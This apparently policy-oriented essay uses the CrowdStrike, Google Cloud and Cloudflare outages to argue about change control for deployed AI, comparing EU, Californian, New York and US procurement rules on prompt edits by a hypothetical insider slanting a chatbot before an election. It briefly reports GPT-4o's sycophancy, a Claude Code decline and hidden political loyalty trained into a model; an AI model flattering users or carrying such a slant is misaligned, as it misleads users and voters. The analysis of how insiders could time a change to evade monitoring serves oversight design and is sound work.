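The mismatch caused no trouble for almost five months because the 12 automated test cases and the patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The company grew more confident with each successful release, although none had tested the field with a specific value.

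At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator passed both patterns after comparing them with the definition, which specified 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list into other memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This protected computers that came online later, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. At first, someone had to restart each machine and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike later offered a USB disk that deleted the file, and on July 22 it introduced an automated method. About 99 percent of Windows sensors were back online by July 29.

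Microsoft estimated that the crash hit less than 1 percent of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). But other people depended on many of those devices, since CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the Fortune 500 companies and 43 US states. Airlines canceled 3,000 flights and delayed another 11,800, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*, and the outage disrupted surgeries and 911 call centers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost $5.4 billion.

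### "Not code or a kernel driver"

CrowdStrike wrote in its first review that Rapid Response Content "is not code or a kernel driver", and repeated this in August. Meyers told the committee that the company hadn't treated these updates as code because they were "strictly configuration information".

Calling the file configuration was accurate, since it held patterns for the sensor to match and the processor never ran it directly. But the sensor read those patterns inside the kernel and acted on them, so a bad pattern could do as much damage as bad code. CrowdStrike's rules should have depended on what the file could make a computer do rather than on its type.

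Exempting configuration also weakened an outside check. Microsoft certifies each new Windows version of the sensor based on tests that use the pattern files current at the time. Files that CrowdStrike sent afterwards changed how the certified sensor behaved without going through those tests.

The outage could happen without anyone at CrowdStrike breaking a rule. Meyers attributed the problem to a fault in the validator and said it "was not a lack of following the process." The committee's written questions cited a Semafor report in which almost two dozen former employees said the company put speed ahead of quality. CrowdStrike denied that poor quality control had caused the outage.

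### The case for a fast channel

Meyers defended frequent updates by saying that the threat landscape changes "sometimes minute by minute". A pattern that stops a ransomware attack today may be useless tomorrow, and a customer who waits for others to test it goes without its protection in the meantime. Meyers also said the validator had been in place for over a decade and that, to his knowledge, this kind of failure had never occurred before.

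At 11 updates a day, CrowdStrike would send about 40,000 updates in ten years, so even a very low failure rate can be expensive. Parametrix's $5.4 billion loss estimate, divided by 40,000, is $135,000 per update, and it counts only losses to Fortune 500 companies. One disaster is a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, and the figure leaves out the losses that CrowdStrike's updates prevented. Still, sending each update to a few machines an hour before the rest would surely cost far less than $135,000, unless the delay often let serious attacks through.

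The argument from speed also applies only to urgent updates, and the July 19 file doesn't look urgent. CrowdStrike said the file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and the sensor had supported that type of pattern since February. The file went through the fast channel because it was a pattern file, whether or not it was urgent.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike now treats these updates as code, a practice Meyers didn't believe was an industry standard. It tests each one internally before releasing it to early adopters and then to wider groups, pausing between groups to look for problems. Customers can choose when each of their systems receives updates, or refuse them, and CrowdStrike can't override that choice. The company also corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and began testing every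 field with specific values.

Meyers said that CrowdStrike would keep sending updates as often as the threats required, so the main drawback of the change is the delay before the last group receives each one.

This remedy wasn't new. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that after the security company Symantec released a faulty update that crashed Windows in 2007, it began releasing updates in stages and built a way to restore a working system automatically. CrowdStrike already released its own code in stages. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) reported that nobody at the hearing asked why the company had exempted pattern files, and that CrowdStrike didn't answer the outlet's emailed questions.

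None of the six findings in the root cause analysis is about who approves an update. That makes sense, because a second engineer reading the new pattern would have seen an ordinary value in a field that the official definition listed, and would probably have approved it.

### Later outages at Google and Cloudflare

A similar failure hit Google Cloud on June 12, 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's report. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a feature to the program that checks whether each request to its services is authorized and within usage limits. Engineers released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only on certain policy data, and none reached it during the rollout. When a policy with blank fields entered the system, the database copied it worldwide within seconds, and the program crashed in every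 region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the feature within 40, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

Google had released the code slowly but the data that triggered it all at once, so the slow release gave it a false sense of safety. An AI company would make the same mistake if it tested a new model for weeks with one system prompt and then changed the prompt for everyone the day after launch.

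On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had an outage that involved a machine-learning model (Cloudflare, 2025). The model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. It uses a file that Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes and sends to its whole network, because "bad actors change their tactics quickly". A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate rows, doubling its size. The file then exceeded a built-in limit, which caused the software that handles web traffic to fail. Errors began at about 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06. No employee had edited the file, so a rule requiring approval for edits to it wouldn't have applied.

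On December 5, Cloudflare engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. They made one change through the gradual release system, then found that an internal testing tool didn't support it. They switched the tool off through another system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare, this second change caused about 25 minutes of errors for customers accounting for about 28 percent of its web traffic. It was the less urgent of the two changes, since the tool had no effect on customers.

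Cloudflare had promised after its November outage to release configuration gradually, but hadn't finished the work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*, such delays happen partly because gradual rollout for every configuration file takes a lot of work and nobody notices the benefit when it succeeds. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built a tool that releases most configuration changes in stages, watches for errors and reverses bad changes automatically. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one.

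### The fast channel in an AI company

CrowdStrike's careful channel included the sensor's AI models. An AI company that tightly controls its weights but lets one engineer edit a system prompt divides its changes in much the same way. Its fast channel consists of prompts, classifier thresholds, keyword lists and emergency blocks on a subject or tool. Staff can correctly call any of these configuration, as CrowdStrike did with its own fast-channel updates.

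Companies also sometimes need to change a model's behavior quickly. OpenAI used a prompt edit to curb GPT-4o's sycophancy before it had restored the old model. But the earlier prompt may have contributed to the problem. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces an instruction from that prompt telling the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin said that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's longer account emphasizes training, so it's unclear how much the prompt contributed. Exempting prompts from review would let a company repair a model quickly, but it would also exempt prompt edits that could cause such problems.

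Automatic validation helps less with AI systems. A validator can reject a file with the wrong number of fields, and a server can fall back on the old file when it can't read the new one. But any English sentence is a valid system prompt, and 0.05 is a valid ranking bonus. To find out what such a change does, someone has to run the assembled system and compare its answers before and after.

Emergency controls need the same tests. In December, Cloudflare's engineers turned off the testing tool with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that is causing problems. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on that kind of rule, and doing so exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. An AI company that expects to block a subject or remove a tool in a crisis could try the change on a test copy beforehand.

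Cloudflare also found that too few people had emergency access. It created backup ways to authorize work on 18 important services and held a drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026. This makes sense for outages, but each additional person with emergency access could also misuse it.

### Accidents and intent

The CrowdStrike outage differs from a harmful change to a chatbot in how soon people notice the harm. A crashed computer shows a blue screen, and failed requests raise error counts. Google's engineers were investigating their outage within 2 minutes, and Cloudflare declared its December incident 3 minutes after the change. When a chatbot slants an answer about a governor's race, the request still succeeds and adds nothing to the error count.

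Even a general decline in quality can be hard to prove. During the Claude Code problems of 2026, Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which InfoQ (2026) summarizes. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing files immediately. The symptoms in the audit closely matched Anthropic's later explanation, which didn't confirm every claim. The decline was accidental and affected many users, and nobody was trying to hide it.

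Staged rollout works only if somebody notices the harm in an early group. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1 percent of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down, and the company would have had an obvious reason to stop. But a slight political slant in a model's answers raises no error in any group, and its author could time it to start after the rollout.

In a book on security and reliability, Google compares a deliberate intruder with an accident at one of its Belgian data centers, where a cat damaged an external power supply and set off a chain of failures. Nobody was trying to hide that outage, whereas an attacker can study the monitoring and avoid setting it off. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, similarly contrasts CrowdStrike's human error with the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders used widely installed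 network software to breach several federal networks. The intruders needed that software to keep working because a crash would have exposed them.

A second approver is a check on the author's intent, because the author has to persuade someone else. The table shows how four controls apply to CrowdStrike's file and to the hypothetical ranking bonus for campaign sites.

| Control | CrowdStrike's file | Ranking bonus for campaign sites |
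|---|---|---|
| Automatic validation | Passed it, because the validator checked it against the definition and not the sensor's code | Would pass it, because the value is valid |
| Staged rollout with error monitoring | Would have stopped it early | Would let it through, because nothing fails |
| Customers choose when to update | Would have protected critical machines | Gives little help, because chatbot users rarely have this choice |
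| Second approver who reads the change | Would probably have missed it | Could see whom it favors and refuse |

The last row assumes that the approver is independent of the author and reads carefully. Staged rollout also gives some protection against deliberate misuse, because colleagues have more time to ask questions. But staged rollout and independent approval mostly catch different problems, and a company that learned only from CrowdStrike might roll out its prompts in stages and still let one person write them without approval.

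Exemptions are also more dangerous when the harm is deliberate rather than accidental. Suppose an AI company makes 100 production changes a day and requires a second person's approval for 90 of them. If accidents are equally likely in every change, about nine in ten will occur in changes that a second person has reviewed. Someone who wants to secretly bias the model will use one of the other ten, so the approval rule gives almost no protection against them.

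The need for speed doesn't justify leaving that gap. Testing and staged rollout can take hours or days, but reading a short change may take ten minutes. At CrowdStrike's rate of 12 updates a day, that would be two hours of work a day, and someone would have to be available at night. When even ten minutes is too long, a second person can check the change soon after it takes effect, as long as the author can't skip that check by calling the change configuration.

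## What do laws and safety frameworks count as a change?

CrowdStrike exempted configuration under its own rules. AI companies also have to follow laws, codes and purchasing rules, which use terms such as "substantially modified" to define when a model needs new tests or paperwork.

These texts impose three kinds of duty. Notice means telling somebody outside the company, such as a regulator, a customer or the public. Assessment means testing the change or analyzing its risks. Approval means getting a second person's agreement before releasing the change. A company can notify a regulator of an untested change, or test a change thoroughly and still let its author release it without approval.

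This section compares the laws and frameworks using one case. At 2 a.m. on the Saturday before the governor's election, an employee of the invented chatbot company adds a line to the public system prompt instructing the model to open with one candidate's achievements and to describe criticism of that candidate as disputed. The employee deletes the line when the polls close on Tuesday. For the European texts, the case is the same edit before an election in an EU country.

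### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter appears in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

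Before releasing a model, a signatory gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. The report must include the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. The AI Office receives all of this except what national security laws require the signatory to redact, and the public gets a summary at most.

The Code also treats versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. Anthropic would therefore have to describe how Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ in their safeguards and risks, even though they share weights.

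A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. The Code's examples are further training, access to more tools, more computing power for each answer (a higher reasoning effort) and material changes in how products use the model. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before release. It must then give the AI Office the update within five business days of signing it off, or up to 15 business days later if it first sends an interim report.

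The company could argue that the overnight edit falls outside these rules. Recital (b) limits the chapter to models and excludes AI systems, and a prompt is part of the system. The Code's examples also mostly concern what a model can do, while the new line only affects what it tells people about one race.

The AI Office could reply that the same recital commits signatories to consider the software around the model when they assess risks. One of the four risks that every signatory must assess is "harmful manipulation", which means strategically distorting the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, especially when they can't reasonably detect it. A hidden slant in a popular chatbot comes close to that description. Signatories must also consider risks to democratic processes and from concentration of power when they draw up their own lists.

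The company would probably win this argument, because the duty depends on whether the change undermines its overall case about risk, and one line about one election rarely would. A permanent slant on every political question would be much harder to defend.

Companies also have a practical reason to read the duty narrowly. The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most systemic-risk evaluations. A company can reuse earlier results that still apply. But if every prompt edit counted as material, an urgent fix such as OpenAI's late-night edit to curb GPT-4o's flattery might have to wait weeks.

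If the edit doesn't trigger an update, the AI Office might still learn of it from a routine one. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. But the slanted line is live for only about four days. If a report includes the prompt from only one day in every six months, there is about a 2 percent chance that it includes the line.

The Code does not require a second person to approve a prompt edit. An update to the Model Report needs whatever approvals the company's own procedures require. The Code also encourages a company to put risk monitoring under an executive who doesn't run research or products, which gives the staff who check risks some independence but not a veto over each edit.

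Its rules on insiders come closer. Samwald and colleagues include senior management in their definition of insider threats, going further than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which excludes sophisticated insiders. But the protections listed are background checks, staff training, isolating models from other systems and checking training data for tampering, none of which would reveal a new line in a prompt.

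The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2, 2026. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists requests for information, access to models for testing, orders to withdraw a model and fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, but it can only discuss edits it knows about.

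### Modified models under the AI Act

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

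If the original model took $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, the threshold for a modification is a third of that, or $2 \times 10^{25}$. A company that spent $10^{23}$ operations on further training would reach half a percent of the threshold. If the company can't determine or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test.

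Computing power is easy to count, and the Commission wanted small companies to be able to adapt models without taking on a large company's paperwork. But it is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior changes. Lamerton and Roger showed that a modest amount of further training can give a model a narrow loyalty to one politician. A new system prompt uses no training compute, so a newspaper that added a slanted prompt to somebody else's model would score zero.

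This test doesn't apply to changes by the original maker. The Commission treats everything the maker does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. The maker must therefore keep its documentation up to date and keep assessing systemic risks, but its changes, however large, don't create a new model with new duties.

The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

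The Act uses the term "substantial modification" in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. Because this rule applies to whole systems, a change to a prompt, a filter or a tool could in principle count.

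The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote. A general chatbot isn't on the list, because a system's intended purpose depends largely on the company's own documents and marketing, and a company that secretly slanted its chatbot would not write that purpose down. The high-risk rules also haven't taken effect yet. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the postponed dates as December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

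### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, and puts most of its duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

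Even if a framework counted prompt edits as changes, the public would learn little about the overnight line. The report covers such things as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers don't have to include the system prompt, so the report could meet every requirement without mentioning the candidate.

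The law's purpose also limits its reach. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps create a weapon, commits certain serious acts without human oversight, or escapes control. A slanted answer about an election is a different kind of harm. American legislators may have good reason to avoid that subject, because constitutional protections for speech would complicate any rule about a chatbot's political opinions.

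SB 53 addresses insiders only in its provisions on model weights. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law defines a weight as a number adjusted through training, so an instruction in a prompt doesn't qualify.

Even fewer changes require an incident report. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorized modification of the weights counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. If an insider secretly retrained the model to favor a candidate, the developer would therefore not have to report it either, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that raised catastrophic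 risk.

A large developer's duty to comply with its own framework may be the most useful provision for controlling production changes. If a company's framework required two people to approve any change to a weapons filter, an unapproved change would break state law as well as company policy. This makes voluntary promises partly enforceable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. The law protects employees who report a breach of it, so a colleague who reported an unapproved filter change would have clearer protection than one who reported the line about the candidate.

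An older California law requires developers to document their training data when they substantially modify a generative AI system or service. The law covers changes outside the model, but editing a prompt adds no training data to document.

New York has largely copied California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The current text, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), also uses the phrase "substantially modified version." It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they apply the phrase, while California requires only a description.

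New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours from the time they determine, or have enough facts to reasonably believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred. It defines such an incident the same way California does, so the shorter deadline makes no difference to the overnight edit.

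The larger difference is a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with it and renew it every two years, or sooner if the reported information materially changes or the model gets a new owner (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The office can also adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). It could use these powers to explain what "substantially modified" means and whether a change to a filter or a tool qualifies.

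New York's RAISE Act does not bind anyone until it takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that in November the office opened registration and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair argument against listing regulated settings in a statute, because the list would soon be out of date. It is a weaker argument for letting each developer define a change, because a regulator can revise a definition faster than a legislature can, and researchers have proposed measured triggers to replace the vague terms.

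### Triggers in company frameworks

Because state law leaves the definition to companies, their own frameworks matter more. The best-known triggers for a new assessment concern capability. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive new assessment once a model had improved in risky areas by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in computing power, or had accumulated six months' worth of further training and similar improvements. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

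The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covered significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if they meant that earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. Its examples were letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. Giving a chatbot the ability to send email might meet that test, but adding a line about a governor's race wouldn't, because it adds no dangerous capability and removes no safeguard against one.

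Companies have made other promises, outside these frameworks, that come closer to covering the overnight edit. Anthropic promised to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt, but that promise covers only one product. The evaluations are also meant to catch drops in quality, and a test of programming skill would not detect a political slant.

xAI's public statements describe a duty of approval, the code review that somebody circumvented in May 2025. But xAI's 2026 framework leaves that duty out, so California's requirement to comply with a published framework gives the state little hold on it.

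### Rules for federal buyers

The US government has dealt with political slant more directly, but only in the language models its agencies buy. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires those models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), turns the order into contract terms.

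Under the neutrality principle, a developer may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. If the invented company sold an agency its chatbot with the same system prompt, the overnight line would violate this principle. Publishing the prompt might be a defense, since users could then find the judgment if they looked.

The notice requirements are weaker than the principle. An agency must request four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, summary documents such as a system card, help for users, and a way for them to report biased answers. System prompts are only on an optional list, along with the kinds of output that filters restrict and the results of bias tests. If the vendor isn't the developer, an agency can also request details of any prompts, classifiers, filters or further training that the vendor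 has added.

According to a footnote in the memo, agencies should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI enhancements, features or components. A reworded instruction is hardly a new component, and the memo doesn't require agencies to cover prompt edits, though an agency could do so in a contract.

The memo's main remedy is to let users report slanted answers afterwards and let the agency end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix the problem. That would help little with a line that disappears on Tuesday night. The memo also doesn't protect voters who use the public chatbot, and it doesn't apply to national security systems.

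Making the executive branch the judge of neutrality is risky because an administration could treat answers it dislikes as ideological and use its contract to press a vendor to change the prompt. Requiring vendors to disclose changes made at a government's request would help expose this. The optional list includes such disclosures, but only for changes made to comply with other governments' rules.

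The memo is in force until December 2027, unless OMB extends it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) applied the memo across that department in May.

The table shows the position in early December 2026 and applies each text to the overnight edit.

| Text | Status | Parts it reaches | Notice of the edit | Assessment of the edit | Second person's approval |
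|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary; the Commission has enforced the underlying law since August 2026 | Weights, tools, reasoning effort, system prompt, safeguards | Only if the edit materially undermines the company's risk case | On the same condition, before release | Not required |
| EU guidelines on modified models | Published July 2025; not binding | Mainly weights that another company retrains with over a third of the original computing power | None | None | Not required |
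| EU AI Act, "substantial modification" | Applies from December 2027 | Any part of a high-risk system | None for a general chatbot | None for a general chatbot | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Weights, plus whatever the developer's framework counts as a substantial modification | None unless the framework counts it | None unless the framework requires it | Not required, unless the framework promises it |
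| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California, though the new office can adopt rules | None unless the framework counts it | None unless the framework requires it | Not required, unless the framework promises it |
| Company frameworks and promises | Vary; state law can enforce what a published framework contains | Mostly gains in capability and major new features | None | Quality tests for Claude Code prompts at Anthropic | Code review at xAI, but not in its published framework |
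| US procurement memo | In force until December 2027 | Prompts, filters and added training, if an agency requests them | Only to an agency whose contract requires it | None | Not required |

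## Which changes should need a second person's approval?

None of the laws in that table requires a company to get a second person's approval before changing a live model. A company that wants such a rule has to write its own and decide which changes it covers. The rule needs to cover the overnight edit without covering so many changes that approvers stop reading them.

### Four rules

A weights rule requires a second person's approval only when someone alters the weights or gives users new ones. Anyone can check whether a weights file has changed, and such changes are rare enough that an approver can spend a day on each. Every product built on a model inherits whatever training put into it, and a hidden loyalty in the weights is very hard to find afterwards. Anthropic already uses two-party control for access to weights. But a weights rule would not have covered either of the unapproved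 edits to Grok's prompt.

A component rule lists the parts of the deployed model and requires a second person's approval for any edit to them. Nobody has to judge whether an edit matters, so an author can't argue that it doesn't, and software can enforce the rule by blocking unapproved edits. This rule takes the most time to follow, because a corrected comma needs the same approval as a new instruction.

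A list of changes that need approval also goes out of date. If the company instead requires approval for everything except a list of exceptions, a setting that an engineer invents next month will need approval from its first day. The exceptions should depend on what a change can do rather than on its file type, since CrowdStrike exempted a whole type of file and one of those files crashed customers' computers.

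An effect rule requires approval for a change if the system's answers before and after it differ by more than a set amount. This rule arguably best covers what users care about, and it can catch a change to a part that nobody thought to list. Chishti and colleagues describe a version for companies that build on somebody else's model. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95 percent of its database tests, format every structured answer correctly and produce no security violations. An update that fails any of these requirements goes to a person for review. They warn that strict thresholds may cause too many false alarms and lenient ones may hide serious failures, and they don't know how many times a test must run before its result is stable.

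A tiered rule sorts changes by how much harm they could do and how easily staff could undo it. An engineer can reset a bad threshold in a minute, but nobody can take back an email an agent has sent or a vote a misinformed person has cast. Abbas and colleagues argue that human review is valuable precisely because it is expensive, so companies should save it for cases where it prevents enough harm to justify the delay. They were writing about reviewing a chatbot's individual answers, but the argument applies equally well to production changes. The weakness of a tiered rule is that someone has to decide which tier each change belongs in.

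### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall combine measured effects with a list of parts. They propose three triggers to replace vague legal phrases such as "material change".

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety prompts, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation under the EU AI Act, and possibly reconsider the model's legal classification |
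| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | An edit to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool access, computing budget or tokenizer | Log the edit and disclose it within a fixed period |

Only the component trigger would reliably cover the 2 a.m. line about a candidate. But none of the three triggers requires a second person's approval, and a disclosure a week later would reach voters after the polls had closed.

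Abraham and Bucknall leave open which behaviors matter and how much drift is too much, calling these normative choices. Their proposal fits models that a company hosts itself, because anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. They expect developers to resist parts of it, since fixed thresholds raise costs, invite audits and remove some of the freedom that silent updates allow. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules about changes.

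### How banks, reactors and medical devices do it

European banks may use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. These estimates feed into the bank's risk-weighted exposure, which is its lending adjusted for risk. A lower exposure lets the bank hold less capital against losses, so banks gain from a model change that makes their loans look safer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes by how much they lower risk-weighted exposure.

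| Fall in risk-weighted exposure | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5% of the whole bank's total, or at least 15% for the loans the model covers | Get the regulator's permission first |
| At least 5% for the loans the model covers | Tell the regulator two months ahead |
| Anything smaller | Report it afterwards, at least once a year |

Suppose a bank's total is €100 billion, of which a mortgage model covers €8 billion. A change that lowers the mortgage figure by 10 percent removes €0.8 billion, or 0.8 percent of the total, so the bank only has to give notice. A change that lowers it by 20 percent removes €1.6 billion and passes both thresholds in the top row, so the bank needs permission.

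Besides numerical tests, the regulation requires permission for some changes whatever their effect, such as a new definition of default. A bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the strictest category that might apply.

After ten years, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, concluded that too many changes required approval. The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) explains that the number of material changes strained supervisors and delayed improvements to the models. Its draft, which needs the Commission's endorsement, keeps the numeric thresholds but automatically requires approval only for fundamental changes, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network. Under the draft, a bank that drops one of its own validation tests without replacing it must tell the regulator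 beforehand, while a bank that makes its tests stricter can report it afterwards.

The rule for US nuclear plants relies more on judgment. The eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* lets an operator change a plant without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the plant's technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. Four criteria cover increases that are more than minimal in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction already covered in the plant's safety report. Two cover new types of accident and malfunctions with new results. The other two cover limits on the barriers that hold in radioactive material and departures from the approved methods of safety analysis. The operator must explain in writing why a change meets none of the criteria and report such changes at least every 24 months.

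In some cases, "minimal" has to be defined by a number. NEI (2000), a draft guide from an industry group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, treats a change that more than doubles the calculated likelihood of a malfunction as more than minimal. An increase in radiation dose counts as minimal only if it is at most a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit, and the new dose stays under a lower guideline value. In one example, the limit is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose), the guideline is 75, and an accident would deliver 50. The operator may raise that to 70 without approval, because the increase of 20 is less than 25, a tenth of the gap. In another, the dose would rise from 25 to 65. That change needs approval even though the final dose is lower, because the increase of 40 exceeds the 27.5 allowed for a single change.

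Medical devices that contain AI improve through repeated updates, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a series of changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a plan with its first application and can then make the authorized changes without a new application for each, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* reports that the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. A change outside the plan may still need a new application.

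In all of these cases the approval comes from a regulator, but changes that don't need it may still need internal approval or review. Under the 2014 banking regulation, even when a change is so small that the bank only has to report it afterwards, the bank must confirm that its own competent bodies approved it. Similarly, the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for inspectors, notes that most plants must have an onsite group review changes to equipment that affects safety, whether or not the NRC has to approve them. So the thresholds in banking and nuclear power mainly determine when an outsider must agree, and they are a poor precedent for letting one employee act alone.

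### Why a number suits capital and not slant

Numeric thresholds work well for banks. The capital rules use risk-weighted exposure, so a change that lowers it by 1.5 percent has a known consequence. The bank has a complete list of its loans and can run the old and new models on all of them. It also knows that decreases are the concern, and the regulation counts only those.

Political slant has none of these advantages. A company can't list the questions that people will ask next week, so it has to test a sample. No direction of change is safe either, because an answer that becomes kinder to one candidate becomes harsher to the rival. The share of answers that change also doesn't measure harm. Shorter recipes could change 1 percent of answers and hurt nobody, while slanting every answer about one governor's race would change only 0.01 percent at the invented service with 1,000,000 messages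 a day, which is a hundredth of a 1 percent threshold.

The bank sets a separate threshold for each model. Similarly, setting one for each subject could partly solve the problem, though it would protect a governor's race better than a county ballot measure that nobody thought to test.

Abbas and colleagues give a more general reason not to combine such harms into one score. They separate failures whose cost can be measured in money, such as a refund paid by mistake, from failures that people can only rank by severity, such as disclosing private data. A system should keep the probability of severe failures under a fixed limit, however well it does otherwise. Slanting an election is clearly a severe failure. Even with a limit, the company would still have the problem of estimating how often a rare failure happens.

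The EBA's written criteria sent too many harmless changes to supervisors, which is some evidence for using numerical thresholds. An AI company can safely use a large measured effect to move a change to stricter review. A small measured effect shouldn't excuse a change from review, because a test can easily miss a narrow effect.

### Eight changes in one week

Suppose the invented service makes eight changes in the week before the election. An engineer corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt. A colleague lowers the threshold of the extremism classifier from 70 to 60 percent, which also blocks leaflets calling for a strike. During an attack, the engineer on duty blocks a phrase that the attackers are using but that also appears in ordinary security questions. Someone removes the main local newspaper from the search sources.

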